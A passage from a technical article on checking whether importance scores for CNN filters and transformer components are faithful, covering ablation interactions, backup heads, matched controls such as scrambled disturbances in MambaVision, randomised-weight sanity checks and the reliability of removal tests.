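Khemais concludes that a null result from removal is not, by itself, evidence that a part is unimportant. A tester who counted only changed answers would record zero for each removal and miss that the margin shrank by 0.5 each time. With $\min(1, f_1 + f_2)$, even an exact measurement of the output shows no change until both filters are removed.

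Khemais removed attention heads and processing blocks from small transformers trained to look up values in a list. In one network, copying another input's value into a single block changed 85% of the answers, but removing the block's contribution left 57% of the answers correct. In another network, a larger removal reversed the effect of a smaller one. The questions came in two formats. After Khemais removed one head, the network gave a particular wrong answer to 93% of questions in the first format but still answered at least 96% of those in the second correctly. When Khemais also removed a processing block from the same layer, the network answered 99.7% of questions in the first format correctly and gave a wrong answer to 97.7% of those in the second.

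Khemais also looked for a cutoff below which the parts' effects can safely be added together. For each combination of removed parts, Khemais measured the largest gap between the logits predicted by the additive theory and those the altered network produced. In the first 14 combinations, the theory predicted the network's answers well when this gap was below 6.78 logits and poorly when it was above 9.95, with no cases in between.

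The cutoff failed when Khemais applied it unchanged to all 39 possible combinations, 25 of them new. Nine broke the rule, and seven fell in the range that had been empty. The general trend remained, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between the size of the gap and the share of answers that the theory predicted correctly. A large interaction is therefore a reason to distrust summed effects, but these experiments did not establish a size below which summed effects are safe to use.

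### Removing pairs and groups

The practical remedy is to remove filters in groups as well as one at a time, and to compare each group's effect with the sum of its filters' individual effects. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) notes that this quickly requires too much computation. VGG-16's 4,224 filters form about 8.9 million pairs and 12.6 billion groups of three, so the tester has to choose which groups to try.

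Filters with similar activation maps are obvious candidates. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, estimate how much two filters in a layer overlap from the correlation $\rho$ between their activations:

$$\text{overlap} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

The overlap is 0.005 for a correlation of 0.1 and 1.96 for a correlation of 0.99. Safaai and colleagues average it over all the other filters in the layer, which gives a general idea of how replaceable a filter is but can miss a single near-copy. In a layer with 512 filters, one partner with a correlation of 0.99 adds 0.004 to the average, less than the 0.005 that would come from a correlation of 0.1 with every other filter. Each filter's highest correlation is a better guide for finding pairs to test by removal. The removal test is still necessary because similar maps do not guarantee that later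 layers can use one in place of the other.

Searching for similar maps will not find backups that are inactive in the intact network. To find those, Gong and colleagues first remove the main group, then measure the effect of also removing each remaining filter. A filter is a likely backup if removing it at that point has a much larger effect than removing it from the intact network. For VGG-16, this method takes about 8,400 removals, while testing every pair of filters would take 8.9 million.

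In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time with this method, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact network. When the researchers first removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The method was therefore finding backups for the particular heads removed, not just heads that become important in any damaged network.

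The output measure has to be one on which separate effects can add. In the five-filter classifier, F1 and F3 contribute separately to the cat logit, but under KL divergence they would seem to compensate for each other, because removing both has a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone. The margin is usually the safer choice. Random pairs from the same layers show how much interaction to expect between filters with no suspected relationship.

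Whether these results count for or against a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to predict the effect of removing one filter from the intact network, a duplicate should score near zero, and single removals are the right test. If it is meant to divide credit among filters that work together, the duplicates should score above zero, and the tester has to remove them as a group. A score may also be meant to show only that a filter carries information about the class. Safaai and colleagues found that this was a less reliable guide to which filters a network can lose than measures of what a filter and its neighbours take from the input. This held for all three networks they trained on CIFAR-100, although in VGG-16 the plain weight norm was still the best single score.

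Calling filters with high frequency-tagging scores "crucial for the model" could mean that each filter is necessary or that the group is. If removing them one at a time has no effect, but removing them together does much more damage than removing random groups of filters from the same layers, then the group may be necessary even though no single filter is.

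## Controls for damage caused by the removal itself

Removing a network's high-scoring filters can do more damage than removing the same number at random, even if the score has not found filters whose information the prediction needs. The high-scoring filters may have large activation values, so that removing them changes the next layer's input a lot. They may also sit in a fragile layer, where any change of that size does serious harm. In both cases, an equally large change at the same place would do the same damage, even if it had nothing to do with what the filters detect.

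Choosing the replacement value carefully makes the inputs to later layers less unfamiliar, but it cannot rule out the possibility that the removal itself caused the damage. Ruling that out requires a matched control, a removal or disturbance that matches the tested one in size, layer or number of filters but is chosen without regard to the score.

### Damage by layer in VGG-19

In 2019, Meyes and colleagues measured how much the damage varies between layers. They removed 10% and then 25% of the filters from one convolutional layer at a time in VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. Each removed group consisted of a starting filter and the filters with the most similar weights, and each filter in the layer was used once as the starting filter. The average damage for each layer therefore does not depend on any importance score.

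Removing 10% of a layer's filters reduced ImageNet accuracy much more for layers 33 and 46 than for the others. (The numbering also counts steps such as ReLU and pooling, so these are the 11th and 15th of the 16 convolutional layers.) At 25%, these two stood out less because the damage had grown sharply for layers 7, 17 and 20. Removing filters from layer 40 hardly affected accuracy. Layers 33, 40 and 46 have 512 filters each, so the number of filters removed cannot explain the difference between them.

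A useless score that happened to be high in layers 33 and 46 would therefore beat random removal from the whole network. But the choice of filters within a layer also matters. Top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the network's top five predictions) varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which quarter of layer 46 the researchers removed. The pattern also differed between classes, so a test of a class-specific score needs a control measured on the same class.

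Some of the variation between layers may come from the removal method. Meyes and colleagues set the filters' weights and biases to zero in a network with batch normalisation, which can leave the removed filters' channels with constant values that differ from layer to layer.

### Scrambled disturbances in MambaVision

Kousar and Zia developed a more exact control for whole blocks. Their main subject was MambaVision-T, an image classifier with 12 "mixer" blocks that pass information between parts of the image. Six use Mamba, which scans the parts in sequence, and six use attention, which lets each part draw directly on the others. The procedure for one block is as follows:

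1. Record the mean of each channel of the block's output over 256 reference images.
2. Replace the output with these means, run all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and compare the predictions with the intact network's on the same images.
3. Compute the change that the replacement made to the output, shuffle it among the channels, and add the shuffled change to the block's normal output. Repeat this with ten shuffles, using each one for all images.
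4. Repeat step 3, but give each channel's change a random sign instead of moving it.
5. Subtract the accuracy after removal from the accuracy after the scrambled disturbance. Compute an interval by resampling images, and correct for having tested 12 blocks.
6. Compare the damage with the size of the disturbance.
7. Average the result over the blocks and check whether it is close enough to zero to count as no difference.
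8. Repeat the comparison with the true class's log-probability and its rank among the logits.
9. Remove groups of blocks, and compare the damage with the sum of the single effects and with scrambled disturbances of the same group.

Suppose the replacement changes three channels by +3, 0 and −4. A shuffle might change them by −4, +3 and 0 instead. Both changes have a size of 5 (the square root of 9 + 16) and enter at the same place, but the second no longer matches what the block computed. If $x$ is the block's output, $\Delta$ the change and $\Pi$ the shuffle, the difference that step 5 measures is

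$$C = \text{accuracy}(x + \Pi\Delta) - \text{accuracy}(x + \Delta)$$

Kousar and Zia call $C$ the content effect. It is positive if removing the block does more damage than the scrambled disturbance.

Using the same images in step 2 makes the comparison much more precise. Removing block L2B4 lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, a net loss of 566 correct answers. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the images where exactly one of the two networks is right. If, for example, 1,200 answers changed from right to wrong and 634 from wrong to right, the standard error of the net change would be $\sqrt{1{,}834}$, or about 43, assuming removal made no difference overall. The loss of 566 would then be about 13 standard errors. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different images would give a standard error of about 122.

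#### The most damaging block

Removing L2B4 did more damage than removing any other block, so an ordinary removal test would rank it as the most important. The table compares it with three others.

| Block | Type | Accuracy lost after removal (points) | Accuracy lost after scrambled disturbance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2B4 | Attention | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| L2B5 | Attention | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| L2B1 | Mamba | 0.08 | 0.11 |
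| L3B3 | Attention | 0.23 | 0.04 |

At L2B4's position, the scrambled disturbance did at least as much damage as removing the block, and random signs caused a similar loss of 1.35 points. Neither loss differed significantly from the 1.13 points lost through removal after correction for 12 blocks. Removing L2B4 produced the largest disturbance in the network, about 0.30 times the size of the signal it was added to. Among the attention blocks, the damage from scrambled disturbances rose almost linearly with this relative size.

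The loss of accuracy depended on which block was removed, not only on the size of the disturbance. Removing L2B5 and removing L2B1 caused disturbances of about the same relative size, but removing L2B5 reduced accuracy seven times as much. Within each stage of MambaVision, the attention blocks always follow the Mamba blocks, so the results don't show whether the fragility comes from the type of block or its position.

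L2B4's high rank therefore reflects the size and place of the disturbance, not the content of the block's output. That output may still be useful, because the scrambled disturbance leaves it in place and adds noise, which may happen to do as much harm as losing the output would. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for scrambled disturbances that used the same shuffle for every block in a stage. The attention blocks carry content that the network needs, but their contributions overlap, so removing one block at a time doesn't reveal it.

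#### Whether the control can detect content

Because failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, Kousar and Zia decided, after a pilot but before the main runs, to count an average content effect within 0.10 points of zero as no difference. For MambaVision-T, the average was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Positive and negative effects can cancel in an average, so they also report every block separately. L3B3 was the only block where removal did significantly more damage than disturbance.

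The same test was run on two networks that use only attention. In the second layer of DeiT-Small, removal caused a drop of 9.7 points and the scrambled disturbance a drop of 5.4, so the control can detect when the removed content matters. But in the first layer, removal caused a drop of 1.4 points and the disturbance a drop of 10.1. Shuffling can move large values into channels whose values are normally small, which may do more harm than removal. Randomizing signs instead avoids this problem, and in MambaVision it led to the same conclusion as shuffling.

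If removing a block does only 0.1 points of damage, its content effect can hardly be 1 point. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the typical content effect by the typical damage, after correcting for noise. The ratio was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T, and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. MambaVision's content effects are small largely because removing any one of its blocks does little damage.

The content effect also depends on the number of shuffles. For the first block of Swin-T, it was +1.65 points with one shuffle and +0.32 with ten.

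#### Accuracy beside log-probability

Removing L3B3 reduced accuracy more than the scrambled disturbance did, but the disturbance lowered the true class's log-probability by 0.066 nats more than the removal did. Across the 12 blocks, content effects on accuracy and on log-probability were practically unrelated (rank correlation 0.06).

The rank of the true class helps explain this. Multiplying logits of 2, 1 and 0 by 1.5 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.79 but keeps their order. A change in log-probability without a change in rank is therefore a change in confidence. For L2B4, removal raised the average of ln(1 + rank), with the top class counted as rank 0, by 0.0238, and the shuffled disturbance raised it by 0.0235. For L3B3, the increases were 0.0019 and 0.0022, respectively. Kousar and Zia conclude that the differences in log-probability are mostly shifts in confidence.

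Removals can easily shift MambaVision-T's confidence because the model is underconfident. It gives its top class an average probability of 0.61, but it is right on 82.2% of images. Removing L3B3 makes the model more confident on average but less accurate, so a test that used only log-probability would have counted the removal as an improvement.

### Controls for filters

The same reasoning leads to six controls for filters.

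| Control | What it rules out | Faithful score | Unfaithful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filters from the same layers | The score only picks fragile layers | High-scoring filters do more damage | Both groups do similar damage |
| Low-scoring filters with equally large maps | The score only picks large maps | High-scoring filters do more damage | Both groups do similar damage |
| Equal-sized disturbance, shuffled across channels | Any change of that size would do the same harm | Removal does more damage than the disturbance | The disturbance does at least as much |
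| Scores shuffled within each layer | Differences between layers produce the correlation | The real correlation exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones | It lies among or below them |
| Scores from a network with randomised later layers | The score ignores what later layers learned | The ranking within the layer changes substantially | The ranking stays the same |
| Separate images for ranking and testing | The ranking fits quirks of particular images | The damage is similar on new images | It falls to the level of random removal |

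The first control should remove the same number of filters from each layer as the scored group does. Suppose removing any ten filters lowers accuracy by 6 points in layer A and by 1 point in layer B. If the ten highest-scoring filters are always in layer A, removing them would do more damage than removing random groups drawn equally from both layers, which would lower accuracy by about 3.5 points. The score would have no advantage over random groups from layer A alone, because removing those would also lower accuracy by 6 points.

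#### Matching filters by size

The size of a removal depends on the replacement. If $a_m$ is the map's value at position $m$ and $r_m$ the replacement value, the size is

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_m (r_m - a_m)^2}$$

The earlier filter's map stays between 5.0 and 5.2, so replacing it with zeros is a large change, while replacing it with its mean is a tiny one. To control for the size of the change, the tester can look for a low-scoring filter in the same layer as each high-scoring one whose removal causes a change of nearly the same size on the same images.

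If there are too few such pairs, a partial correlation serves a similar purpose. With $r_{sd}$ for the correlation between score and damage, $r_{sa}$ for score and size, and $r_{da}$ for damage and size, it is

$$r_{sd\cdot a} = \frac{r_{sd} - r_{sa}r_{da}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sa}^2)(1-r_{da}^2)}}$$

Suppose score and damage have a correlation of 0.6, and damage and size have a correlation of 0.7. The partial correlation between score and damage, controlling for size, is then only 0.09 if score and size have a correlation of 0.8, but 0.57 if that correlation is 0.3.

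A low partial correlation means that the size of a filter's map would predict the damage almost as well as the score does. The score could still be right, since filters with larger maps may really matter more. This control is hard to use on mean activation, because filters with equally large maps tend to have similar mean activations.

#### Shuffling a disturbance across channels

Removing one filter changes one channel, so shuffling moves the whole change to another filter's channel. After ReLU, this can produce negative values, which later layers never receive in normal use, because setting a map to zero subtracts its values and the other map's values may be smaller. The control works better before ReLU or, in a ResNet, on the contribution that a block adds to its input, because negative values are normal there. The tester should check that the original and shuffled changes are still equally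 large when they reach the next layer.

Randomly flipping the sign of the change caused by removal is no use as a control for a single filter. Removal sets the filter's map to zero, and flipping that change doubles the map instead. For small changes, KL divergence doesn't depend on the sign, so doubling the map would do as much damage as removing it, even if the filter's content were essential. Random signs are more useful for a group of filters, because only some of the changes are flipped.

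#### Shuffled scores and separate images

In the earlier example with three filters in each of two layers, the pooled rank correlation was 0.54, although the score ranked the filters backwards within both layers. Shuffling the scores within each layer gives 36 possible arrangements, with an average correlation of 0.77. The real scores give the lowest correlation of the 36, so the 0.54 is evidence against the score.

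Using separate images to score and test filters matters most when the scores come from measured removals. Suppose 1,000 filters have no effect, but each measurement contains random error. The ten filters with the highest measured effects will average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero. They will seem important again if tested on the same images, because the errors will be the same, but their average on new images will be close to zero. Kousar and Zia's 256 reference images were among their 50,000 test images, but the problem was negligible. Excluding the reference images changed none of the effects they rechecked by more than 0.024 points.

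### Randomised weights

The fifth control in the table comes from work on heatmaps that score the pixels of an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the heatmaps. If a heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on what the randomised layers had learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the heatmaps with those from normal training.

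The heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, so both methods passed. Those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. For gradient times input, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell to zero almost at once, but it stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmaps after the researchers randomised several blocks.

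#### Later replies

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept the idea of the randomisation check but object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when the weights are randomised. A method that produces pure noise scores very well because its heatmap changes completely every time. Guided backpropagation did badly in the randomisation check, but it did clearly better than plain gradients when the researchers blurred high-scoring image regions and measured the fall in the prediction. They recommend using randomisation only to test whether the weights affect the heatmap at all.

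Binder and colleagues also explain why a good heatmap may change only partly when a network's later layers are randomised. The earlier activations stay the same, and strongly active channels tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of channels is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. By their theorem, when the first group's contribution to a randomly weighted unit is positive, the second group contributes more in at most about 3% of cases. Skip connections preserve even more. When they randomised one convolution near the end of a ResNet-34, the network's logits still correlated strongly with the original ones.

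The result of the randomisation check also depends on how it is done. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used artificial tasks in which each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these tasks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the method of randomising the weights also affects the result. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) points out that passing is only a minimum requirement. For example, *SUNY* (2023) builds heatmaps from the filters of a VGG16 and shows that they change when the weights are randomised. This is evidence that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but not that the filters used to build them matter to the prediction.

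#### Adapting the check to filters

The choice of which weights to randomise matters when testing filter scores. Two heatmaps of an image are comparable even if the network's weights change, because the pixels stay the same. But a filter with new random weights is a different filter, and there is no reason to expect its old and new scores to agree, so nearly any score would pass if the whole network were randomised.

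The informative version of the randomisation test keeps the filter and everything before it, and randomises only the later layers. The filter's activation maps then stay exactly the same, as do its mean activation, weight norm, class selectivity and the frequency-tagging score of Böge and colleagues. For each of these scores, the correlation between old and new values is exactly 1. The scores may still correlate with the damage from removing a filter, but they don't measure how later layers use it.

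Gradient times activation scores should change after randomisation, because the gradient passes through the later layers. Their absolute values may still keep some of their old order, for the reason Binder and colleagues give, so a partial correlation between old and new scores is no reason to reject the method. A more useful test is to remove filters from the trained network using each ranking separately. If removal by the randomised network's ranking does as much damage as removal by the trained network's ranking, the score gains nothing from what the later layers have learned.

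### Is the test itself reliable?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked the removal tests instead of the scores. They used both forms of the test on pixels. In one, they changed pixels in order of score, starting from the most or the least relevant. In the other, they changed single pixels and correlated each pixel's score with the effect of changing it. They compared four scoring methods and an edge detector on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a small convolutional network.

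To measure consistency, they treated each image as a judge that ranks the five methods and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

A value of 1 means that the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. No value for the single-pixel correlation exceeded 0.18.

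Average scores can be precise even when agreement between images is low. With 10,000 images, their confidence intervals were very narrow. But the best method on average may not be the best for a particular image, which also matters for local filter scores. A tester comparing several filter scores can compute alpha in the same way and report it beside the averages.

The two orders of removal gave opposite rankings. Gradient times input was among the best methods when the most relevant pixels went first and the worst when the least relevant went first. In the second order, the edge detector was among the best, although it ignores the network. Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons:

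- Edge-like heatmaps give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information.
- Signed scores put pixels that work against the class at the bottom. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing such pixels could hardly raise the probability. On the 1,600 images with confidence of at most 80%, the signed methods did better than random.

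The first reason depends on image layout and has no close equivalent for filters. The second applies directly to signed filter scores. Using the margin instead of the probability avoids the ceiling.

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the tests with one another across images.

| Tests compared | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels and most relevant first | 0.00 | 0.34 |
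| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Most relevant first, with random colours and with the average colour | 0.57 | 0.77 |

They read the low and variable values as a sign that the tests measure different things. The second row may show a different problem. A good heatmap should produce a large drop in the first order and a small one in the second. If the correlations are between the raw drops, as the formulas suggest, a positive value means that images with large drops in one order also tend to have large drops in the other. Some images are probably easy to disrupt whatever the tester removes. For filters, a tester could reduce this effect by measuring the average drop that random removals cause for each image and subtracting it before comparing tests.

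#### Work since 2025

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 scoring methods on a ResNet50 and found that their ranking changed substantially depending on what replaced the removed pixels. None of the standard replacements it tested both removed information well and kept the image close to what the network normally receives. The reverse test, which starts with a fully replaced image and restores the most relevant pixels first, gave steadier rankings. However, 80% of its score came from images far from normal ones, so steady rankings alone do not make a test trustworthy.

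Even in a linear model, the best importance score provably depends on how the inputs are changed. If the output is a sum of terms $w_i x_i$, setting one input to zero changes the output by the whole term, so gradient times input is the best score. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the input changes the output by an amount that depends only on $w_i$, so the plain gradient is best. Similarly, for filters that feed a linear layer, setting maps to zero favours gradient times activation, while adding noise of a fixed size would favour internal influence, which leaves the activation out.

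Other recent papers address this by using or recommending more than one test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two replacements because the results depend on which replacement is used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) describes two further problems with removal tests on very large images. First, a score can do well on the test because of the shape of the removed region rather than its content. This problem has no direct counterpart for filters. Second, the evidence can occupy less than 0.01% of an image, so the first step of an evenly spaced removal curve deletes all of it, and the curve cannot show whether the score ranked it first. The same can happen with filters, because a step of 5% removes 211 of VGG-16's 4,224 filters, which could easily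 include every filter that matters to one class.

A deliberately wrong score can also do well on a test. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a heatmap method designed to be incorrect, outperformed leading methods on existing measures. For filters, the layer averages used earlier as a baseline can serve as the fake score. Any test they pass is measuring differences between layers.

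It is just as useful to test a score that should pass. In a network that ends like the five-filter classifier, with average pooling and a linear layer, setting the map of a filter in the last convolutional layer to zero must change the difference between two logits by exactly the filter's signed contribution. If the correlation between contribution and measured change is not 1, the removal or the measurement contains a mistake that must be fixed before the test can be used to evaluate other scores.
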